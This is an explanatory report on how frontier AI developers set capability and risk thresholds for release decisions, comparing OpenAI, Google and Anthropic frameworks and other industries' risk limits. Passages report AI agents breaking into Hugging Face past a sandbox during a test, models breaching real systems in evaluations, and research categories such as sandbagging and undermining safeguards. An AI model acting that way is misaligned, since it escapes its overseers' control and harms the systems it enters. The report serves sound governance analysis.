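# Which risks should change an AI release decision: capability thresholds and the role of law

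## What thresholds do in a release decision

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before developers deploy one, they check whether it could contribute to a few very grave harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The result can lead them to delay, restrict or withhold the model. Most leading developers have published a policy on how they do this, generally called a safety framework. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies rely on thresholds, which are lines the developer draws in advance. If a model crosses one, the policy calls for some action, usually stronger protection or a halt.

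When developers set a threshold, they promise that if a model can do X, they will delay it until protections Y are in place. Policy writers call this an if-then commitment, and Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on the idea.

### What the developer decides

In everyday speech a company either releases a model or doesn't. In practice it decides at least five things, and it can answer them differently for the same model:

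- whether to train the model further;
- whether to let its own staff use the model for real work;
- whether to give access to selected outsiders, such as vetted customers or security testers;
- whether to open the model to everyone, through an app or a programming interface;
- whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can then copy and run on their own computers.

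OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's process into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. By then, OpenAI had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The early stages matter because harm can begin there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone, which isolates a model from outside computers. It now also monitors its frontier models whenever they use tools internally, and believes frontier models should be trained without live internet access.

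Publishing the weights differs from everything else on the list because the developer cannot undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can later add a filter or cut off a user. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024 that, with the technology of the time, anyone could remove the refusals from a model whose weights were public. So an ability that is tolerable in a hosted model can be intolerable in an open one. The Carnegie Endowment does not propose a general rule, however, because open models have large benefits, and some risks might justify tighter control of a hosted model without justifying the loss of those benefits.

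A threshold can apply to only one of these steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts a version of OpenAI's framework with two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

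### Risk before and after safeguards

In this field, risk means how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the word in this sense. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access or protecting the weights from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

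OpenAI's first framework scored each model twice per category, before and after safeguards, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. As METR quotes it in the March 2025 edition of its survey, OpenAI would deploy only models whose score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop further only those whose score was high or below. But it set the strength of its security by the score before safeguards. Ordinary users use the model with its safeguards in place, while a thief who has the weights can remove them and restore the full original risk.

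A third quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, including the risk already posed by rivals' models. A model can have a large residual risk and a small marginal one if a competitor already offers the same ability with weaker protection. People disagree about whether that should count in favour of release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that one company's caution may achieve little if others press on. They also warn that a developer allowed to loosen its safeguards on these grounds has an incentive to understate the risk it adds.

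### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has the capabilities that bring it under the strictest duties. A regulator can check this number early and with little effort, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, points out that better algorithms may produce a high-risk model with less computation than once thought necessary, and that many large models have only harmless abilities. The Forum would use compute at most as a first filter.

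A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Developers mostly haven't adopted risk thresholds, even though this is the limit people care about. The reasons are easier to see in a worked case.

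### From harm to decision in one case

The Carnegie Endowment works through help with chemical and biological weapons, and the biological half of its example shows every step.

*The harm* is mass death from a deliberately released pathogen. The Carnegie Endowment does not settle how much damage counts as catastrophic, but it offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

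*The threat model* is an account of who causes the harm, by which steps, and where the AI model helps. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress, would remove the limit on expertise. The threat model also depends on facts outside AI. For instance, strict control of DNA synthesis might prevent even a well-advised attacker from getting the materials.

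The capability follows from the threat model. The Carnegie Endowment sets its threshold at a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. These details matter because a model that helps a trained virologist may be of no use to a novice.

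*The test* has to measure uplift, which is how much the model increases someone's ability to cause harm compared with a stated baseline without it. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each produced and released the weapon. Testers can instead give participants laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out where advice helps most. A far cheaper method is to ask the model biology questions, which was the most common approach when the Carnegie Endowment wrote about these tests.

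The cheap tests are easier than the task in the threshold, so a model that fails them probably falls short of the threshold, but a model that passes may not have reached it. Even a failure means little without good elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, because a different prompt or an extra tool might have changed the result. For both reasons, developers may leave a safety margin by strengthening protection when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, before it becomes dangerous.

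In the Carnegie Endowment's version, the safeguards must reliably keep a determined user from getting the advice and make it highly unlikely that a terrorist group obtains the weights. Outside testers can check the first by trying to break the protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, has a similar threshold for people with basic technical training. To address it, the company uses separate classifier models that guard against dangerous use, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its rules), and security controls. Anthropic expects these to be enough but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt. Safeguards also add computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for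 OpenAI's new monitoring.

The developer then makes *the decision* by comparing the safeguards with the two demands. If the safeguards meet both, the developer can release the model with them in place. If they meet both only when users are vetted, it can release the model to vetted users. If they fail, the Carnegie Endowment would have the developer neither deploy nor even store the model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Publishing the weights would defeat the safeguards in every case, so it needs a separate decision.

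In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment thought the best models fell short of this line. The question is no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic already runs the protections it attaches to its version of the threshold and promises to maintain them.

### Why developers draw the line first

If a developer finished a model before asking how much help with a weapon is too much, it would have to decide with customers waiting, rivals close behind, and none of the safeguards built. The Frontier Model Forum argues that decisions made without thresholds tend to become ad hoc, and that protection against the gravest harms may take significant resources and lead time.

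Some evidence suggests that setting a threshold in advance changes what a company does. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and testing teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its standard in time. This is a company's account of itself, so it deserves only moderate weight. Thresholds also have a political advantage, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can sign the same if-then commitment. In the sceptic's view, it should require little more than the tests.

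Advance commitments also give a developer a reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold, if crossing it triggers expensive protection or a pause. Early advocates of these commitments underrated this problem. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave it as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment recommends advance commitments where prevention is feasible, but expects them to work badly for damage that builds up over many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may do more good.

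### Why developers measure capability

The weapon case also explains the choice of measure. The yearly harm that a model adds is roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of people who attempt such an attack in a year, p₁ their chance of success with the model, p₀ their chance without it, and D the damage from one success. (This assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try.) Take invented figures in which the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%. If 20 people try each year, that adds 1.8 successful attacks a year. If one person tries each decade, it adds 0.009. The capability is identical in the two worlds, and the risk differs by a factor of 200.

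A developer can run experiments to measure the uplift, p₁ − p₀. It has no comparable way to measure N, and D depends on the pathogen and the public response. The Frontier Model Forum notes that aviation regulators can set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of well-understood failures. Frontier AI has no such records. Capability is therefore a compromise, since it is closer to the harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks in December 2025. Whoever writes a capability threshold still makes some guess about N and D, often without stating it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in their decisions.

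OpenAI has since proposed a more general threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), the company wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a shared capability limit. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish a model that is good at biology from one that is good at law, so it could hardly replace a threshold based on a threat model.

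### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. OpenAI followed in December with a version marked "beta". In May 2024 the UK government and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that the signatories agreed to publish frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to proceed only if residual risk stayed below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Legislators built on these frameworks in the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

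In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. California's law defines "catastrophic risk" by numbers of casualties or dollars of damage. Anthropic uses the same term in its plain sense, for the most severe harms, and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

Company frameworks have loosened in one respect. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. As Williams and Freund describe, it dropped its earlier commitment to pause when it could not put the required protections in place. It kept its existing protections but turned several stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

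## Choosing which harms can hold back a release

A general-purpose model could contribute to almost any kind of harm, from libel to a pandemic, and no developer could test for all of them before every release. So each company's safety framework covers only a few. The company may still delay a release over another harm, but its framework doesn't require it to.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published its method of selection as a set of conditions, which makes the method easy to check. The conditions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April. The company starts with a broad assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. If a capability creates a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI treats it as a "Tracked Category" when the risk meets all five of these criteria:

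- *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm in that area.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* At least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources but without frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of the baseline. The outcome includes its scale, the kind of attacker and the cost, so an old crime can count as new if AI makes it far larger or cheaper.
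- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

A biological attack meets all five criteria. It is plausible because a novice with expert advice from an AI model might make a known pathogen, and measurable because OpenAI has tests for each stage from the first idea to the pathogen's release. It is severe because the most dangerous agents could kill millions. The risk is new because novices had no such adviser in 2021, and the harm is irreversible because nobody can recall a contagious disease once it spreads.

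OpenAI also tracks cyberattack and "AI self-improvement", the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Some other capabilities could contribute to severe harm but fail at least one criterion. OpenAI calls these Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), undermining safeguards, surviving and replicating without human help, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these. Some of them can also raise the safeguards that a tracked capability needs, but none has its own threshold for stopping a release. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, an outside commentator doubted whether OpenAI would measure the Research Categories at all, and noted that OpenAI's promise to publish results covers only the Tracked Categories.

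The five criteria appear to have stayed in place in 2026, although OpenAI has announced changes to the framework around them. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the document. The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach beyond the current framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not the choice of harms. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still relied on the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page up to 9 November include no replacement for the April 2025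 version.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document with a different list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy EU and California law. Its section on identifying risks describes the same broad assessment but leaves out the five criteria. It also sets a far lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An attack on a hospital network that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but fall well short of the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI keeps both documents in force and uses the older one for its own view of the most serious risks.

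### How Google and Anthropic choose

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) describes how the company surveys a wide range of risks and picks the areas where its early research suggests severe risks are most likely. Google then identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level.

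Suppose that one path to a blackout requires a model that can find an unknown flaw in a grid operator's software, write code to exploit it and stay hidden for weeks. The attacker can supply everything else. Those three abilities make up the capability level, and an attacker cannot complete the path with a model that lacks even one of them. Google therefore considers the risk from a model below all its levels acceptable. This reasoning is sound for the paths Google has foreseen, but such a model might still enable others.

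Google doesn't make a working test a condition for putting an area on its list. That may be why its list includes nuclear weapons and manipulation, which OpenAI does not track. In the April version Google also added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. (They have nothing to do with OpenAI's Tracked Categories.)

Anthropic's policy sets a minimum list of threat models that every Risk Report must cover, and leaves the criteria for choosing risks to the reports themselves. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months and state in each one the criteria it used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. It can therefore add a threat model from one report to the next without amending the policy. The policy describes catastrophic harm by example, as existential threats or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems".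 For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as Covid-19.

The resulting lists overlap less than one might expect:

| Harm | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes, with separate rows for known and novel weapons |
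| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes, but threat models still in development | Yes | No row |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Yes | Yes | No row |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Research only, in several categories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Yes, but approach still exploratory | Yes | No row |
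| Bar for severity | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | "Severe", with "significant" one step lower | Existential threats or destabilised global systems |

The most surprising gap in Anthropic's column is cyberattack. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations, so the company can hardly consider the capability remote. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic sets a very high bar for severity, and a cyberattack can cost billions of dollars without destabilising the world. Other risks in its column also cover part of the danger, such as sabotage by a misaligned model inside an AI company. OpenAI, by contrast, thinks that a model that can find and exploit flaws in all software could lead to catastrophe, for instance if a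 single attacker used it against military or industrial systems.

Anthropic might still hold back a model because of its hacking ability, even though its table has no row for that risk. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in cases its commitments do not cover. But it has published no threshold that outsiders could use to check that decision.

### Four hard cases

OpenAI has explained why it doesn't track nuclear weapons. The entries in this table for suicides, job losses and concentration of power come from applying the wording of OpenAI's criteria, and OpenAI might judge some of them differently.

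| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uncertain | No | Yes | Yes, if AI supplies the missing expertise | Yes |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Yes | Partly | Only if added together | Uncertain | Not for the total |
| Large job losses | Yes | Partly | Probably | Only by scale or speed | No |
| Concentration of power | Yes | No | Not in deaths or dollars | Possibly | Yes |

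**Nuclear weapons** don't meet the measurability criterion. OpenAI says that basic design information is public, but that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it cannot build a test that tracks the danger. The causal pathway is also less plausible, because a builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot's advice can't supply. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons, and it tests those refusals. If a model could seriously help with a nuclear weapon, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

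**Suicides linked to chatbots** don't meet OpenAI's severity criterion if it counts each death separately. But its definition of severe harm, unlike the one in its legal framework, doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident. If a hypothetical chatbot had 500 million users and raised their yearly suicide rate by one in 100,000, it would cause 5,000 extra deaths a year, which meets OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm. The requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" would then keep these deaths off the list. Each death is final, but the total grows over many conversations, and the developer can change the model or restrict who uses it before the total reaches thousands. The developer would have to notice the increase first, and an increase of one in 100,000 is very hard to detect in a population where suicides happen anyway.

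**Large job losses** could pass the severity test. If five million people each lost $60,000 a year in wages, they would lose $300 billion a year in total, although an economist might object that this isn't net damage if output rises at the same time. The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion again excludes them, because employers take months or years to replace staff, and governments can retrain people or support their incomes in that time. Job losses are also hard to predict from tests, though this is a lesser obstacle. A developer can test whether a model does an accountant's tasks but can't tell from the result how many accountants will lose their jobs.

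**Concentration of power** fits the criteria worst, even though it might be the hardest of the four harms to reverse. A small group could use AI to do the work of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a ruler normally needs. No capability test closely tracks the chance of this, since it depends on who controls the model and what institutions stand in the way, so the "measurable" criterion excludes it. Read literally, the "severe" criterion excludes it too, because OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and dollars, and a seizure of power might cause few deaths or injuries and little financial loss.

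According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that commercial competition limits the concentration of power. That may be true of power among AI companies, but competition does little to stop a government or an insider from misusing a model that a company has already built. Anthropic comes closer to this problem in its row on automated research, where it mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power. It also recommends that developers across the industry, at that stage, prevent insiders, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's own rules of use, but it does not promise to do so itself.

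### Testing the criteria

Requiring a harm to be "measurable" can exclude harms that are likely but hard to measure. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the Tracked Categories as areas where the company already had mature evaluations, so the list partly reflects what researchers had learned to test by 2025. A company that never develops a test for a harm never has to track it. OpenAI tries to offset this by promising research and periodic reviews, but that promise is weaker than a deadline.

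Long-range autonomy shows what can go wrong when a company leaves a risk untracked. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. In April 2025 the company judged the threat model too immature for tracking. Fifteen months later its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model with this ability and strong hacking skills could get past a sandbox. Cyberattack was a Tracked Category, with its own requirement for safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, but long-range autonomy had no threshold of its own that could hold back a model.

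The criterion is still defensible, because a developer that lists a harm it can't test for must either hold back every model or ignore the entry. OpenAI's earlier framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes its removal on the grounds that it never made sense and OpenAI ignored it. OpenAI could take a middle course, though, and tighten safeguards as uncertainty about a danger grows, instead of waiting for a good test. For a model that hides its abilities, it considers using a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do, and it could treat other poorly measured dangers the same way.

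"Net new" is less of a problem than its name suggests, because the definition includes scale and cost. OpenAI's own threshold for cyberattacks covers models that increase an old harm by automating and multiplying existing kinds of attack. By that reasoning, a model that caused a tenfold rise in online fraud should qualify too. A stricter reader could exclude it because fraud already exists. Since the wording sets no minimum increase, the company has considerable discretion. The fixed baseline is a strength, however. If developers compared each model with last year's models, every step would look small, even if the total change was large. Anthropic similarly avoids this by using the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline for novel weapons.

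Because the last criterion uses "or", slow damage can still qualify if nobody can remedy it. But a developer has to judge this before the damage starts, and the remedy may depend on someone else. For example, a legislature could remedy job losses by paying for retraining, but that possibility doesn't help the people who lost their work if it never does. Still, the criterion has a sensible purpose, because delaying a release matters most when there will be no chance to correct a mistake afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment's doubts about advance commitments for slowly accumulating damage are consistent with this reasoning.

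OpenAI also applies its criteria unevenly. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in capabilities could be irremediable and have severe, "hard-to-predict" consequences. The path from self-improvement to harm is much less clearly defined than the path to a biological attack. The path for concentration of power is equally unclear, and the harm may be just as irreversible, but OpenAI doesn't track it. Self-improvement is easier to measure, which explains part of the difference. The rest seems to be judgment, and OpenAI calls its assessment "holistic". The five criteria are better understood as a way to explain and challenge the list than as a procedure for producing it.

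### Other policies for other harms

Developers respond to complaints about omissions by saying that a safety framework is only one of their policies. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms that fall below the framework's threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get enough attention. It dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 and handles it through rules against political manipulation and through investigations of misuse. In October 2026, its news page included posts about new protections for teenagers. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google points to its general practices for responsible AI.

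This is a fair answer for suicides. A developer can train a model to respond well to someone in distress, restrict access by age and watch for failures, and it can improve these measures after release. A long list of thresholds would also leave the developer's testers less time for each one.

But the other policies may not have the same force. One example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported on the October 2026 version, which makes harm minimisation a core value. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. Those models were already in use, so falling short of the Spec evidently doesn't hold back a release the way a High rating without adequate safeguards is supposed to.

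Usage policies are weakest against job losses, because they work by forbidding some uses, and a firm that automates its accounts department is using the model as the developer intended. OpenAI says that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions at the level of society, and it supports state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It could say the same about job losses. That may well be correct, but OpenAI would then be leaving the harm largely to others, with no policy of its own that covers it.

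### The model and its deployment

All these lists assume that danger lies mainly in what a model can do, but safety arguably also depends on how the model is used. An IT department and a thief could use a model to write the same polite email asking an employee to confirm a password. Whether the email is harmful depends on who sends it, to whom and with what access, and an evaluation of the model before release will not reveal any of that.

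The developers accept much of this. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing the model beforehand. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may have to reassess an existing model if it publishes the weights or lets customers retrain the model, even though the model is unchanged. Google considers the scope of a deployment when it estimates the remaining risk. In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI says it checks at each stage whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and its access.

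*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small misuse would probably be discovered before large misuse, and the company could then withdraw the model. This is persuasive for fraud and many cyberattacks, which vary in scale, but much less so for a pandemic, because the first successful misuse could also be the largest. The argument also doesn't apply to models with published weights, which the company can't withdraw.

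Capability still matters because it limits the harm any deployment can do. A model that cannot help make a pathogen poses no such risk in anyone's hands. Within that limit, the actual harm depends on how the model is deployed, and for some harms deployment accounts for most of the difference in risk. To prevent suicides, a company may need to hold back a companion app that talks to lonely teenagers every night for months. The same model in a programming tool would pose hardly any suicide risk, yet both products would fall on the same side of a capability threshold.

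A developer could list ways of using a model alongside abilities. Anthropic already does this in one row, on misaligned AI. That row applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model could therefore cross that threshold without becoming more capable, because the company gave it more to do.

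## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

A risk threshold would make developers state the guesses about attackers and damage that a capability threshold usually leaves unstated. Regulators in some older industries have set risk thresholds for decades.

### Limits in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals as fractions of the risks people already face. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the limit on prompt deaths would be one in two million a year.

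According to Koessler and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) justified its safety goals by comparing nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. It also consulted the public. In 1990 the commissioners told NRC staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The goals never became a regulation. They mainly influenced the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants need new safety measures.

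In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This figure is usually traced to accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them. The 100 was a convenient round number, so even this limit rests partly on a guess.

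Britain uses two limits. In its nuclear industry, a plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year, and a risk below 1 in a million per year is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, reviewed the risks people accept in common activities such as driving to decide what is tolerable.

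British regulators also limit societal risk, which is the risk that a single event kills many people. For the transport of dangerous substances, they consider a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people unacceptable, and a chance of 1 in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office accepts only 1 in 100 billion for the same number of deaths. These limits cover different activities, but that alone can't easily explain why the Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter. Regulators agree much more on individual risk, for which many use 1 in a million per year, possibly because they copied one another.

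### The argument of Koessler and colleagues

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds apply directly to the harm society cares about. Capability is only a proxy for that harm, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also points out.

A risk threshold can also use the same unit for different dangers. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately might accept ten times more expected damage from one than from the other without noticing. If it measures both in expected deaths or dollars, it can compare them and put its safety work where it helps most. As with a capability threshold, the company commits to a risk threshold in advance, but it doesn't commit to particular safeguards, so it can switch to better ones as they appear.

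A limit on risk needs careful definition. US regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI company that split biological attacks into ten scenarios and applied one unchanged limit to each would accept ten times the total risk. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months fits a company's business cycle, but a terrorist group may need several years to develop a weapon. Koessler and colleagues also recommend measuring the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

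Koessler and colleagues argue against letting risk thresholds decide releases mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Researchers lack past incidents to study and poorly understand how the systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences. This uncertainty makes it easier for a company that must stay below a threshold to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate outside assessors about each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

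One proposal is to use a limit on risk indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A regulator, or for now a company, first decides how much risk is tolerable. The company then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to the harm, and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company pairs it with safeguards that should bring the risk back down. Before a release, the company tests the model for the capability.

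The risk estimate should inform the capability threshold but not determine it. A company may have good reasons to distrust the estimate, or may think the capability has unusually large benefits. Koessler and colleagues also allow the estimate a limited direct role, in which a company whose estimate exceeds the limit must tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

This proposal doesn't remove the uncertainty, because any error in the estimate behind a capability threshold carries over to the threshold. But outsiders can criticise the estimate before a release depends on it.

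### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year. A new model would raise the chance by half, to 1.5 in 10,000, which adds 50 expected deaths a year. If society tolerates 10 more a year, safeguards must prevent 40 of the 50, or 80%.

In general, the safeguards must remove a share of

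1 − T / (p × u × D)

where T is the tolerable number of added deaths, p the yearly chance without the model, u the proportion by which the model raises it, and D the deaths from one attack. If the result is negative, the model needs no safeguards on this account.

Now suppose that the starting estimate of 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

| True yearly chance without the model | Expected deaths without the model | Deaths added by the model | Share that safeguards must remove | Increase tolerable without safeguards |
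|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 | None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 98% | 1% |

The required reduction in added risk ranges from zero to 98%. An 80% reduction leaves one-fifth of that risk and a 98% reduction leaves one-fiftieth, so the 98% standard is ten times stricter. An error in the number of deaths or in the model's effect would matter just as much, because the formula multiplies both by the share of risk that remains.

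The last column shows the indirect use. With the central estimate, the company would set its capability threshold at a model that raises the chance of an attack by 10%. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right threshold could be anywhere from a 1% to a 100% increase.

The expected number of deaths also doesn't show whether people would die separately or in one disaster. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a million deaths means ten expected deaths a year, but many people would regard it as worse than ten separate deaths every year. Regulators who limit deaths therefore usually set a maximum probability for each of several death tolls, with lower maximums for larger tolls.

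### Attempts to estimate the risk from AI

Researchers have tried to replace the invented figures with real estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studied one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

- how many people there are with each level of scientific training;
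- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory;
- what share the authorities or other defences would stop;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people would die if it did.

Righetti drew the values from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. He then estimated the effect of an AI system that enabled another 10% of science graduates to make influenza, as measured in a randomised trial, and could also help to write attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

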